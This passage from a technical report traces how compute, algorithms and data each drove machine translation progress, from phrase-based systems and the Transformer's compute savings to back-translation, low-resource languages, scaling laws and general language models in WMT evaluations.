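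To match the neural score at 3 million words, the plain phrase-based method would need less than an eighth as much text, since it already scored 16.4 with 0.4 million words. At 24 million it would need about twice as much text as the neural method, and at 386 million about six times as much, if its scores kept rising at the rate of the last four doublings. The value of the neural method thus rose from well below 1 to about 6 as the corpus grew, which makes it a scale-dependent improvement, measured in text instead of compute.

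In the 1997 experiments, by contrast, the neural networks needed only a tenth as many examples as their rivals. But those experiments used a language of 30 words, in which even 500 sentences contain every word many times. In real text most words are rare, and a phrase table can reuse a translation that appears only once in the training data, whereas a network needs many examples to learn it. A small experiment in 1997 therefore could not have shown how the method would behave on real text, even with perfect measurements.

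Sennrich and Zhang (2019), in *Revisiting Low-Resource Neural Machine Translation*, replied that neural systems had done badly on small corpora because researchers used settings meant for large ones. They tested German-to-English translation with as little as 100,000 words of parallel text. With that little text, an untuned neural system scored zero and a phrase-based system scored 15.9. They then split words into a smaller set of pieces, trained on smaller batches and used much more dropout, which switches off units at random during training to keep the network from memorising its examples. The tuned system scored 16.6.

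That would put the crossing point at or below 100,000 words, about 1/150 of the figure Koehn and Knowles had found. The ratio is very rough because the languages and test texts differed. The comparison also leaves out the phrase-based method's best resource on a small corpus, a language model trained on plenty of extra text, which added more than 5 points at the small end of the Koehn and Knowles experiment. Still, the reply shows that much of the supposed need for data was a lack of know-how. The advantage continued to depend on scale, and with 3.2 million words the tuned system's lead over the phrase-based one grew from less than 1 point to about 6.

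## The Transformer, 2017: how much compute a better design saved

The neural translators of 2014–2016 owed their success to both faster hardware and new ideas. The Transformer, which eight Google researchers introduced in June 2017, is easier to judge because GPUs had become only about three times as fast since 2014, and the researchers published estimates of the training compute that their system and its rivals had used. Estimates of how much compute the new design saved still range from nothing to 77-fold, mostly because they compare it with different older systems.

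### Why recurrent networks leave a GPU waiting

A recurrent network's state after each word depends on its state after the previous word, so a 30-word sentence takes 30 steps in order, even on a GPU that can do thousands of multiplications at once. Engineers use more of the GPU's capacity by processing many sentences in parallel. However, Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *Attention Is All You Need* that long sentences take up so much memory that few fit on the chip together.

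Their Transformer keeps the encoder and decoder but drops recurrence. Earlier systems used attention to let the decoder consult the words of the source sentence. The Transformer also applies attention within a sentence, so that the numbers for each word draw directly on those for every other word. This is self-attention. For each word the network calculates a query, a key and a value, which are all lists of numbers. It compares the word's query with every word's key to decide how relevant each word is, then takes a weighted average of the values:

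Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ) V.

Q, K and V are tables with one row per word, and dₖ is the length of a key. Softmax uses exponentials to turn scores into weights, as it did in earlier attention.

Suppose a sentence contains "the river bank". To translate "bank" into French as *rive* or *banque*, the network has to work out which kind of bank it is. Let the query for "bank" be (2, 0, 1, 0), so dₖ is 4 and its square root is 2. In this example, the first number of each value is high for words about water, and the second is high for words about money. Real networks use longer lists, and their numbers don't have such clear meanings.

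| Word | Key | Query × key | Divided by 2 | Exponential | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | (0, 1, 0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.06 | (0, 0) |
| river | (1, 0, 2, 0) | 4 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.47 | (10, 0) |
| bank | (2, 1, 0, 0) | 4 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.47 | (4, 6) |

The score for "river" is 2×1 + 0×0 + 1×2 + 0×0 = 4. The weighted average of the values is 0.06 × (0, 0) + 0.47 × (10, 0) + 0.47 × (4, 6) = (6.6, 2.8). The value for "bank" alone was mostly about money, but the result is mostly about water, which makes *rive* the more likely translation.

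Dividing by √dₖ matters more when the keys are longer. Keys in the Transformer have 64 numbers, and if those numbers vary independently with a variance of 1, a typical score before the division is about 8 in size. Without the division, a word that scored 8 points more than another would get about 3,000 times its weight, and training would barely adjust the weights of the lower-scoring words.

The calculation for "bank" doesn't depend on the result for "river", so the program can obtain every score in the sentence from one multiplication of Q by K, the kind of operation GPUs do best. The layers still have to run one after another, but the encoder has six however long the sentence is. In training, the decoder can also process all its words at once, because the program already has the correct translation. To keep the network from copying the answer, the program sets the scores of later words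 to minus infinity, which gives them zero weight. A finished system still writes translations one word at a time, so the gain in speed applies mainly to training.

Self-attention also puts any two words one step apart, so the error signal between distant words does not fade as it can in a recurrent network. Self-attention alone does not encode word order, so "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" would be indistinguishable. Vaswani and colleagues added a pattern of numbers to each word to mark its position. The number of scores grows with the square of the sentence's length, but most sentences are too short for this to add much computation.

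### Training compute and BLEU in 2017

Vaswani and colleagues trained two sizes of Transformer on one machine with eight Nvidia P100 GPUs. The base network took 12 hours and the big one 3.5 days. They compared both with earlier systems on the WMT 2014 news tests.

| System | English–German BLEU | Training FLOP | English–French BLEU | Training FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu, recurrent | – | – | 39.2 | 1.0 × 10²⁰ |
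| Google, recurrent | 24.6 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ | 39.92 | 1.4 × 10²⁰ |
| ConvS2S, convolutional | 25.16 | 9.6 × 10¹⁸ | 40.46 | 1.5 × 10²⁰ |
| Mixture of experts | 26.03 | 2.0 × 10¹⁹ | 40.56 | 1.2 × 10²⁰ |
| Baidu, combined | – | – | 40.4 | 8.0 × 10²⁰ |
| Google, combined | 26.30 | 1.8 × 10²⁰ | 41.16 | 1.1 × 10²¹ |
| ConvS2S, combined | 26.36 | 7.7 × 10¹⁹ | 41.29 | 1.2 × 10²¹ |
| Transformer, base | 27.3 | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ | 38.1 | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ |
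| Transformer, big | 28.4 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ | 41.8 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ |

Even the base Transformer beat every earlier system on English–German, with a seventh of the compute of Google's single recurrent network. On English–French, which had eight times as many sentence pairs, the base Transformer scored lower than all the earlier systems but used at most a thirtieth of their compute. The big Transformer scored highest on English–French, with less than a quarter of the compute of any earlier system.

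These comparisons rely on BLEU alone, which is a poor guide when the systems have unrelated designs. Details of scoring also matter. Vaswani and colleagues give the big network's English–French score as 41.8 in their table but 41.0 in their text. Chen, Firat and colleagues (2018), in *The Best of Both Worlds*, trained the same design, scored it more strictly and got 40.73.

Vaswani and colleagues estimated the FLOP figures by multiplying the training time by the number of GPUs and by a fixed speed for each type of GPU, rather than by counting operations. For the big Transformer, that is 302,400 seconds × 8 GPUs × 9.5 trillion FLOP per second = 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. This method treats a GPU as calculating throughout, even if it spends half its time waiting for the previous word to be processed. It therefore overstates the compute that recurrent networks used, and the comparison partly reflects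 how well the Transformer suits the hardware, although it seems to measure the algorithm alone.

### The 61-fold saving and its baseline

*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) measures how far the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance has fallen. Its baseline for translation is the 34.8 BLEU that Sutskever and colleagues reached on English–French in 2014. Three years later, the base Transformer passed that score with 61 times less training compute, a halving every six months. The speed of the GPUs the two groups used rose only by a factor of 2.7, from about 3.5 to 9.5 trillion operations a second.

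Better methods therefore contributed far more than better chips over these three years, but the figure of 61 depends heavily on the baseline. The tables OpenAI published with Hernandez and Brown's result list 465 teraflop/s-days for the 2014 system and 8 for the Transformer. (A teraflop/s-day is a trillion operations a second for a day, or 8.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP.) The 2014 system combined five networks. An earlier OpenAI analysis, *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, had estimated 85 to 93 teraflop/s-days for one of them, so the baseline would have been a fifth as large for a single network, though a single network scored only 30.6.

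Combining networks takes a lot of compute to gain a few points, so the Transformer's savings are much larger when it is compared with combined systems than with single networks.

| Older system | Test | Score to match | Transformer | Saving in compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five LSTM networks, 2014 | English–French | 34.8 | Base | 61-fold |
| Google, single network | English–French | 39.92 | Big | 9-fold |
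| Mixture of experts | English–French | 40.56 | Big | 5-fold |
| ConvS2S, combined | English–French | 41.29 | Big | 52-fold |
| ConvS2S, single network | English–German | 25.16 | Base | 3-fold |

Hernandez and Brown calculated the first two savings. The others are based on the full training compute that Vaswani and colleagues reported, which makes them somewhat too low, because the Transformers probably matched the older scores before training ended.

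A small change in the performance target can also change the measured saving a lot. In image recognition, Hernandez and Brown found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a network from 2012, had fallen 44-fold by 2019. AlexNet reached 79.1% accuracy after 90 passes through its training images, but it had already reached 78.8% after 62. If its creators had stopped there, the measured saving would have been 30-fold.

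The two compute estimates behind the 61-fold ratio also come from analyses with different assumptions. OpenAI usually assumed that GPUs reach a third of their maximum speed, and so put the Transformer's training at 89 teraflop/s-days. Vaswani and colleagues' figure for the big network works out to 266 teraflop/s-days, so the choice of method alone changes the estimate by a factor of three.

Self-attention accounts for only part of the saving. By 2017 researchers had also added ordinary attention, word pieces, deeper networks and better optimisers, all of which the Transformer used or built on. The 9-fold saving over Google's 2016 network is a better guide to what the new design and its training methods added, although it still includes gains from a better fit with the GPU.

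Hernandez and Brown think figures like theirs understate algorithmic progress, because the measurement starts only when some system has reached the target. The 61-fold saving leaves out whatever neural translation had already gained over phrase-based systems, which were so close to a plateau that they might not have reached the 2017 scores with any realistic amount of compute.

### The same training techniques on a recurrent network

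A new design usually arrives with new training techniques, which researchers could also have applied to the old one. Chen and colleagues, who included two of the Transformer's inventors, tested this. They took Google's recurrent network and gave it the techniques that had come with newer designs:

- label smoothing, which trains the network to give the correct word somewhat less than 100% probability;
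- layer normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside each layer in a steady range;
- multi-head attention, which calculates several sets of attention weights side by side;
- synchronous training, in which all the GPUs update the network together.

They also gave the encoder more layers that process the sentence in both directions. They called the result RNMT+ and trained it on the same type of GPU as the Transformer.

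| | Transformer, big | RNMT+ |
|---|---|---|
| English–French BLEU | 40.73 | 41.00 |
| English–German BLEU | 27.94 | 28.49 |
| Passes through the English–French data | 8.3 | 8.5 |
| Operations to process one sentence pair | 31.2 billion | 28.1 billion |
| Sentence pairs per second per GPU | 50 | 30 |
| GPU-hours for English–French | 1,920 | 3,840 |

Google's original network had scored 38.95 on English–French, so the changes added about 2 points and removed the Transformer's lead in quality. RNMT+ scored slightly higher than the Transformer, but its lead on English–French was smaller than the 0.6 points that Chen and colleagues could gain by tidying up the output before scoring.

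Which model took less compute to train depends on whether one counts operations or GPU-hours. Multiplying the passes by the operations per sentence pair, the recurrent RNMT+ needed about 8% fewer operations than the Transformer for English–French. But it took twice as many GPU-hours, because its GPUs were idle more of the time. (RNMT+ ran on 32 GPUs and the Transformer on 16, so some of the difference may come from coordinating more machines.) On a computer that did one operation at a time, RNMT+ would have trained slightly faster, so the Transformer's entire advantage in this comparison comes from its fit with parallel chips.

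Still, RNMT+ owed some of its quality to the Transformer. Multi-head attention came from Vaswani and colleagues, and removing it lowered RNMT+'s score by 0.6 points and the Transformer's by 0.9. Removing label smoothing lowered RNMT+'s score by 0.7 points and the Transformer's by 0.2, and neither network could train stably without layer normalisation. Chen and colleagues also combined a Transformer encoder with a recurrent decoder, which scored 41.12. A recurrent encoder with a Transformer decoder scored only 39.92, so self-attention seems to have helped more in encoding the source sentence than in generating the translation.

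Teams had good reason to switch, since twice the speed let them run twice as many experiments on the same machines. *Context in Neural Machine Translation* (2019) reports that virtually all the systems in WMT's 2018 news task used the Transformer. The top-ranked English–German entry, from Facebook, also trained with less precise numbers, which made training nearly five times faster on a machine with eight GPUs. That gain doesn't appear in a count of operations, because the count stayed the same.

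### A gain that may grow with scale

Chen and colleagues compared their networks at roughly one level of compute. Gundlach and colleagues tested whether the gain from the Transformer changes with scale. In the revised version of their study, they trained LSTM networks and Transformers of increasing size, up to 29 million weights, to predict the next word piece in English web text. They measured loss, which falls as the network gives more probability to the piece that actually comes next. Text is never fully predictable, so they assumed that loss cannot fall below 1.9. Above that floor, they fitted one curve to each design, with C as training compute:

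Transformer: loss − 1.9 = 86.2 × C^(−0.093)

LSTM: loss − 1.9 = 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

The Transformer's curve is steeper, so its compute-equivalent gain rises with compute (C) in proportion to C^(1 − 0.067/0.093), or about C^0.28. Every 10,000-fold increase in compute multiplies the gain by about 13.

| Point of comparison | Extra compute the LSTM needs |
|---|---|
| Loss of 5.3 | 7.9-fold |
| Loss of 4.4 | 29-fold |
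| Compute levels of 2017, extrapolated | About 77-fold |

Most other changes saved much less compute. A newer way of marking word positions cut the compute needed by a factor of 1.44, a newer activation function by 1.17, and a better placement of layer normalisation by 1.87. The gains also did not multiply when combined. Four changes that should together have made a modern Transformer 3.55 times as efficient as one from 2017 made it only 1.33 times as efficient, and the two curves had almost the same slope. Gundlach and colleagues suspect that removing one part from a well-tuned system hurts performance more because the other parts were tuned to work with it, much as a Model T engine would perform worse in a modern car than in a Model T. The same problem could affect the scores that Chen and colleagues obtained by removing one technique at a time.

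The 77-fold figure is close to Hernandez and Brown's 61, but the match is weak confirmation because the two studies used different tasks and baselines. The figure is also an extrapolation. On the fitted curves, a 77-fold gain corresponds to about 5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, probably a few hundred times the compute of the largest experiments. Gundlach and colleagues tested how their long-range estimates change if the difference between the slopes is 25% larger or smaller. The same test for 2017 gives a range of roughly 40-fold to 140-fold. The estimate has already changed once, since Forethought's August 2026 essay *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* quotes 91-fold from an earlier version.

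The LSTM may also have been at a disadvantage. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale up Transformers and much less time on LSTMs, and Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that better settings could narrow the gap. In their LSTM, error signals travelled back over at most 32 word pieces, while the Transformer could connect pieces up to 128 apart. This limit would matter less in translation, where many sentences are not much longer than 32 pieces.

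The result is hard to reconcile with RNMT+, a recurrent network that matched the Transformer at about 10¹⁹ FLOP without using more operations. The most likely explanation is again the baseline, which for Gundlach and colleagues was a single-layer LSTM without attention, of a kind available in 2012. RNMT+ had fourteen layers, attention and the newer training techniques. Recurrent networks could probably have achieved much of the 77-fold gain too, once they had attention.

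Evidence from translation itself also points to a smaller effect of scale. In *Data Scaling Laws in NMT*, Bansal, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022) trained a standard Transformer, a decoder-only Transformer, and a Transformer encoder with an LSTM decoder on up to 512 million English–German sentence pairs. While text was the bottleneck, loss fell in proportion to D^(−0.285) for all three, where D is the number of sentence pairs. The system with the LSTM decoder needed about 8% more text than the standard Transformer to reach the same loss, and because the exponent was the same, that percentage did not grow with scale.

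But this system kept the Transformer's encoder, which mattered more than the decoder in Chen and colleagues' experiments. Bansal and colleagues warn that very different designs might behave differently, though they note that a 2017 study of LSTM networks found similar slopes. In speech recognition, by contrast, Droppo and Elibol found in 2021 that Transformers improved faster with scale than LSTMs.

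The studies also differed in what they varied. Bansal and colleagues added text while keeping network size fixed, whereas Gundlach and colleagues increased both together. Both results could be right if extra text helps Transformers and LSTMs about equally but extra weights help Transformers more. In that case, the Transformer's advantage would grow mainly for developers who could afford larger networks, and a translation team with a fixed model size would see little of that growth.

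## Languages with much text and languages with little: the contribution of data

Developers now train most translation models on many languages at once. In a given year they use the same chips, network and training methods for German and Guarani, and the main difference is how much text is available in each language. Comparing languages within one year therefore holds hardware and algorithms nearly constant, which no comparison across decades can do.

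### The spread in 2026

*M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) tested 53 language models on 29 languages. Each model translated the same English sentences into a language and back, and a panel of three language models scored how much of the meaning survived, with scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1. German averaged 0.88, Guarani 0.31, Quechua 0.30 and Fijian 0.29. German makes up about 6% of the pages in Common Crawl, a large public archive of the web, and Fijian about 0.0001%.

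Across the 29 languages, the correlation between the score and the logarithm of this share was 0.86, so the share alone accounts for about three-quarters of the variation. Judging from German and Fijian, ten times as much text corresponds to a score roughly 0.12 higher. Saphra and colleagues note that BLEU has risen with the logarithm of training data in every era of machine translation, including the era of Google's n-gram models.

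The clearest exception is Maltese, which scored 0.74 with a share of only 0.003%. But Maltese is an official language of the European Union, so it has far more professionally translated text than its web presence suggests. Its score is therefore probably still consistent with the rule that languages with more data score higher.

Languages differ in more than how much text they have. Developers test and tune their models more carefully for German, and German is closely related to English. Relatedness doesn't seem to explain the pattern, because the correlation was 0.86 among Indo-European languages and 0.84 among the rest. Some models also split Khmer or Tigrinya into 10 to 13 times as many word pieces per character as English, so each sentence takes more compute to process.

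An experiment with German alone removes these differences. *Understanding Back-Translation at Scale* (Edunov et al., 2018) reports results for German-to-English systems trained on samples of one corpus. The system trained on 5.2 million sentence pairs scored 28.3 BLEU, compared with 24.3 for 640,000 pairs and 13.5 for 80,000. German grammar was the same in all three cases, so a shortage of text is enough to make German difficult to translate.

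### More text or a bigger model

In 2022, Meta's No Language Left Behind project released NLLB-200, which translated between about 200 languages. Meta's next large attempt covers 1,600 of the world's roughly 7,000 languages. *Omnilingual MT* (Alastruey, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trained Llama 3, a general language model with 8 billion weights, further on text in these languages. The table gives scores for translation into English on a test set in 275 languages. The metric, chrF++, is somewhat like BLEU but mainly matches runs of characters instead of words.

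| Parallel sentence pairs available | NLLB-200 | Llama 3, 8 billion weights | Llama 3, 70 billion weights | Omnilingual, 8 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 50 million | 61.5 | 61.0 | 65.0 | 65.1 |
| 1 million to 50 million | 52.4 | 39.8 | 47.6 | 53.5 |
| 40,000 to 1 million | 32.1 | 27.5 | 33.3 | 38.7 |
| 1,000 to 40,000 | 25.5 | 21.6 | 26.2 | 27.6 |
| Under 1,000 | 22.7 | 20.6 | 24.0 | 21.6 |

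The last two columns compare two ways of improving on the smaller Llama model, using a version almost nine times as large or training the smaller one on more text. For the languages with the most text, both gained about 4 points. For languages with 40,000 to 1 million pairs, the larger model gained 5.8 points and the added text 11.2. For languages with almost no parallel text to add, the larger model gained 3.4 points and further training only 1.0.

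One would expect this pattern if data were the bottleneck for the middle rows, but other factors also affect the comparison. Alastruey and colleagues also enlarged the model's vocabulary and tuned it specifically for translation, which probably explains some of the gain in every row. NLLB-200 is also at a disadvantage in the lower rows because it doesn't support some of those languages, so the evaluators had to label them as related or neighbouring ones.

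### Back-translation

Neural systems have no separate language model that can learn from text in one language, as statistical systems did. Back-translation gives them another way to use such text. For an English-to-German system, it works as follows:

1. Train a system in the opposite direction, from German to English, on the real sentence pairs.
2. Let that system translate a large collection of German sentences into English.
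3. Pair each machine-made English sentence with the German sentence it came from.
4. Train the English-to-German system on the real and synthetic pairs together.
5. If desired, use the new system to make better synthetic pairs for the opposite direction, and repeat.

The errors are mostly in the English, which the final system uses only as input, while the German it learns to produce was written by people. When Bansal and colleagues deliberately damaged training pairs, errors on the output side did more harm than errors on the input side.

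Edunov and colleagues used this method to set a record on the 2014 English-to-German news test.

| Training data | BLEU |
|---|---|
| Earlier Transformers, real pairs only | 28.4 to 29.2 |
| Their own Transformer, 5.2 million real pairs | 30.9 |
| With 24 million synthetic pairs added | 34.5 |
| With 226 million German sentences back-translated | 35.0 |

Back-translation added about 4 points, as the same system scored 30.9 without synthetic text and 35.0 with it. Most of that gain came from the first 24 million sentences. The usual comparison, with earlier Transformers, gives a gain of about 6 points.

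Synthetic pairs helped somewhat less than real ones. Edunov and colleagues started with 640,000 real pairs and added the rest of the corpus, with either its real English side or a machine-generated one. The synthetic version achieved 83% of the real version's gain on news and 67% on mixed text.

It is not obvious whether to credit the gain to data, compute or algorithms. Data deserves part of the credit, because the new information comes from German text that people wrote. Turning that text into training pairs takes compute. Training on 128 GPUs took 3 hours and 20 minutes with real pairs only and 22.5 hours for the 35.0 system, not counting the time to translate 226 million sentences. Training longer on the real pairs alone would have gained little, because that training had already converged.

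The gain also has an algorithmic part, which the experiments isolate quite well. The usual way to generate the English was beam search, which looks for the most probable translation. Edunov and colleagues instead let the system pick each word at random according to its probabilities. This gave more varied English but also more mistakes, such as a "Mr President" that was nowhere in the German. Averaged over five test sets, 24 million synthetic pairs from beam search raised BLEU from 31.0 to 31.8, and the same number from random sampling raised it to 33.5. The German text was the same in both cases, so about two-thirds of the larger gain came from the better way of generating pairs. The remaining third is best attributed to data, which was usable only because compute was cheap.

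Random sampling did worse than beam search when only 80,000 real pairs were available, because the reverse system was already so poor that extra noise hurt. Back-translation can still help the languages with the least text, which need synthetic text most. In a test by Alastruey and colleagues, it added 4.4 chrF++ points for translation from English into these languages, compared with 1.7 for those with the most text. This was possible because the reverse systems had learned from hundreds of languages at once, and so were not limited to the few pairs available in each.

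There was still a limit to how much synthetic text was useful. With the total amount of training text fixed, translation into English from the lowest-resource languages was best at 20% synthetic text. At 75% it was more than a point worse, although translation from the languages with more text was still improving.

### Mined pairs and related languages

Some translations on the web are not labelled as translations. To find them, a program converts every sentence in two large collections into a list of numbers, using a network trained to give similar numbers to sentences with the same meaning in any language. It then finds the closest English sentences to each foreign sentence and keeps the pairs that are close enough. People usually wrote both sentences, so these pairs count as data, though finding them takes a good network and a lot of computation.

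NLLB-200 relied heavily on mining. For the Omnilingual models, Alastruey and colleagues mined only about 100,000 new pairs in about 60 languages, and the average score for translation into English rose only from 42.09 to 42.16. Their training text already included mined pairs like those NLLB-200 used, so this small gain is only weak evidence of how much mining originally contributed.

Multilingual training needs no new text in the low-resource language. One network learns all the languages with the same weights, so what it learns from Spanish also helps with Catalan. Alastruey and colleagues found surprisingly good translations for some languages with fewer than 1,000 parallel pairs. On inspection, these languages seemed to be close relatives of high-resource languages.

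Transfer is therefore an algorithmic gain, but it depends on other languages' data and to some extent on compute. Languages must share the limited capacity of a small network, and the Omnilingual model with 1 billion weights fell furthest behind the larger ones on the hardest languages. Transfer also helps more with understanding a language than with writing it. When the older models translated from English, their output was close to random for all but 300 to 400 languages. The Omnilingual models raised the number of languages with better than near-random output to about 1,200.

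### Predicting loss from the amount of text

Researchers have also fitted equations to the effect of text and model size. For an English-to-German Transformer, Bansal and colleagues found that

L(D) = 1.969 × (1/D + 0.057)^0.285,

where L is the loss on new sentences and D is the number of training pairs in millions. The constant 0.057 stands for the limited capacity of the network and gets smaller as the network grows.

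Suppose a team has 1 million pairs and wants to predict the loss with 10 million. With 1 million, the bracket is 1 + 0.057 = 1.057, and the loss is 1.969 × 1.057^0.285 = 2.00. With 10 million, the bracket is 0.157 and the predicted loss is 1.16. We can also halve the constant 0.057 to estimate the loss for a network with more capacity.

| Sentence pairs | Loss | Loss with the capacity constant halved | Reduction |
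|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 2.00 | 1.98 | 1% |
| 10 million | 1.16 | 1.10 | 6% |
| 100 million | 0.91 | 0.78 | 15% |

Better hardware makes larger networks practical, but by this formula a larger network is nearly useless with 1 million pairs and valuable with 100 million. The two terms in the bracket are equal at 1/0.057, or about 18 million pairs. Well below that, the amount of text is the main limit, and most languages are far below it. However, the formula covers only a network trained on one language at a time, so it leaves out transfer between languages, which is the main reason large networks help low-resource languages at all.

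Cleaning the text changed the multiplier in front of the bracket but not the exponent. Based on the fitted values, training on unfiltered web text took about 1.8 times as many pairs as training on filtered text to reach the same loss, as long as the amount of text was the limiting factor. This matters little for German, but a language with only 100,000 pairs in total may have no extra text to make up for the noise.

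Only back-translation changed the exponent, which fell from about 0.28 for real pairs to about 0.19 for synthetic pairs. While text is scarce, each doubling of real pairs cuts the loss by about 18%, and each doubling of synthetic pairs by only 12%. Using a larger network to generate the synthetic text lowered the loss but didn't restore the exponent.

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Machine Translation*, Ghorbani, Firat and colleagues (2021) ran the complementary experiment, varying the size of the network while training on 2.2 billion sentence pairs, enough that text was not the bottleneck. Loss fell toward a floor as a power of the encoder's size times a power of the decoder's. Enlarging the decoder helped more than enlarging the encoder, but growing both together was close to the best use of a given number of weights.

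Ghorbani and colleagues also trained networks entirely on back-translated text. Making these networks larger stopped improving their results on new sentences at about 400 million weights, roughly the size of the network that had produced the synthetic English. The researchers suspect that the size of that network sets the limit, but they did not test this. If they are right, a team cannot keep getting better results from a fixed stock of synthetic text by buying more compute.

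### When loss falls and translations get worse

To measure loss, researchers give the model the correct earlier words of a human translation at each step. When the model translates for a user, it has to build on the words it has already chosen itself. Loss and translation quality usually improve together, and Bansal and colleagues found a nearly linear relation between loss and BLEU as they added training text.

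Ghorbani and colleagues found that the relation between loss and BLEU broke down on some tests. When the German side of the test was the original text and the English side was translated from it, larger networks had lower loss and higher BLEU. When the English was the original, as it is for most real users, loss kept falling as networks grew, but beyond a certain size BLEU stopped improving and then declined. BLEURT, a learned metric, showed the same pattern, so the result wasn't specific to BLEU.

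Isik, Ponomareva and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Downstream Task Performance of Large Language Models*, found a similar problem with pretraining, in which a model learns from general text before it learns from translations. They pretrained a model with 3 billion weights on web text and then trained it to translate from English. When half of the web text was in English and half was in the target language, BLEU rose predictably as the amount of web text increased.

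With English-only web text and a small set of English–French translations, BLEU rose at first and then sometimes fell as pretraining continued, even though loss on the translation task kept improving. Someone who looked only at the loss could have kept adding English text after it had started to make the translations worse.

It is unclear how general this is. The same English-only pretraining caused no such decline for German or Romanian, and French-only pretraining worked well for French. Isik and colleagues suggest that text in the language the model writes matters more than text in the language it reads. That would fit with multilingual models struggling to write rare languages. With 21 billion tokens of English–French translations, pretraining made almost no difference.

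### Whether the gap has narrowed

The gap between high-resource and low-resource languages has narrowed but is still large. Burkert and colleagues compared models released between May 2024 and June 2026 and found that the average score rose from 0.33 to 0.51 for low-resource languages and from 0.82 to 0.85 for high-resource ones. Part of the narrowing is a ceiling effect, since German and French had little room to improve. But the improvement in low-resource languages is real, and the best recent models score about 0.74 on them. The low-resource average in 2026 is still well below the high-resource average in 2024.

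Alastruey and colleagues used a metric calibrated on human ratings to estimate how many of 1,560 languages each system could translate into English well enough to convey the core meaning most of the time. The estimate was 221 for NLLB-200 and 440 for the best Omnilingual model. The test text was the Gospel of John, and the Omnilingual models had trained on other parts of the Bible, so 440 may be too high for everyday text. But human raters also preferred the Omnilingual models. In 18 directions from a higher-resource to a lower-resource language, they gave Omnilingual translations an average of 2.99 out of 5, compared with 1.61 for the strongest competing systems.

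More data was probably the main cause in the Omnilingual case. Compute helped generate some of that data, and transfer extended its benefit between languages. The cause is harder to identify for the commercial models that Burkert and colleagues tested, because their developers rarely disclose their training data. Using extra compute to let a model reason before it answered improved translation in all 27 comparisons, but only by 0.05 on average.

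None of this has moved many languages into the top group. By the same estimate, NLLB-200 and the Omnilingual models each translate only about 130 of the 1,560 languages well. Alastruey and colleagues had professionals translate about 2,200 sentences into each of 109 low-resource languages to add good-quality text. They found translation to be clearly better above 1 million sentence pairs, and each language would need about 450 times as many sentences to reach that point.

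## General language models as translators, 2022–2026

Developers built nearly every earlier system in this record to translate. Developers of general language models instead spend most of their compute training the models to predict text of every kind. Translation improved largely as a by-product, so this episode shows how a huge increase in compute affects an ability it was not mainly meant to improve. That effect became harder to isolate over time because developers also began training general models on translation exercises, usually without publishing how many.

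### How a text predictor learns to translate

A general language model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of one) in web pages, books and computer code. To get a translation, a user can write "English: the white house. French:" and let the model continue with *la maison blanche*. Most of these models process the English and French as one continuous text, without a separate encoder. Developers usually train the model further to follow instructions, so a user can simply ask for a French version.

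One source of this ability is text that happens to contain the same content in two languages, such as language lessons and bilingual websites. For *Searching for Needles in a Haystack* (2023), Eleftheria Briakou, Colin Cherry and George Foster of Google searched the training text of PaLM, a Google language model from 2022. They found more than 30 million translated sentence pairs in at least 44 languages, although nobody had deliberately included translation examples. They then trained smaller models of 1 billion and 8 billion weights, both with and without such bilingual text. Removing it made translation substantially worse, though the loss was smaller for the 8-billion-weight model.

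Larger models therefore seem to learn more about how languages correspond from text other than translations, perhaps because words for the same thing occur in similar contexts in every language. If so, compute replaced some of the parallel data, although a comparison of two small models is weak evidence about models a hundred times larger. PaLM was trained on few translated pairs compared with dedicated systems such as Google's 2016 network, which had 36 million for English and French alone.

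### General models in the WMT rankings

At WMT in 2023, only two of the evaluated systems relied on large language models, and they did well in most language pairs. A year later, Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2024) reported in *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* that a general model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, won nine language pairs. Human translations reached the top group in seven of eleven language pairs.

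The human translations also fell in the rankings when annotators used the more detailed MQM protocol. According to *REBEAL* (2026), they ranked first in five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023, but second, sixth, eighth and ninth in the 2024 campaigns. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) re-examined part of the 2024 data and found the machines more accurate than the human translators, though the order of the systems changed with the scoring method.

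The 2025 evaluation was larger and harder. In *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) compared 60 systems. Participating teams submitted 36, and the organizers collected the rest from general models and online translation services. For news, speech and social media, the organizers used a program to select the documents that looked hardest to translate. They then used automatic metrics to narrow the field to about 18 systems per language pair. For most pairs, annotators used Error Span Annotation to score each passage of roughly 100 words twice, on a scale from 0 to 100.

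Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first or tied for first among machine systems in 14 of 16 language pairs. It matched or beat the human translation in 10 of the 15 pairs that had one. The table shows the six pairs in which annotators also scored ONLINE-B, an anonymous commercial translation service.

| From English into | Human | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Best entry built on a model under 20 billion weights | ONLINE-B |
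|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serbian | 88.7 | 94.2 | 92.2 | 90.6 |
| Bhojpuri | 92.6 | 94.9 | 91.1 | 67.2 |
| Japanese | 89.2 | 85.8 | 85.7 | 78.0 |
| Estonian | 83.1 | 78.8 | 72.6 | 60.2 |
| Icelandic | 87.5 | 77.6 | 63.2 | 51.8 |
| Egyptian Arabic | 78.5 | 60.6 | 51.9 | 1.7 |

Gemini beat the commercial service in all six. The Arabic score of 1.7 probably reflects the wrong variety of Arabic more than bad translation, because many systems wrote standard Arabic instead of the Egyptian dialect. ONLINE-B may also use a language model, so the last column may not represent only older technology. By 2025 the distinction between language models and translation systems had largely disappeared, since all but one of the participating teams used a generative language model.

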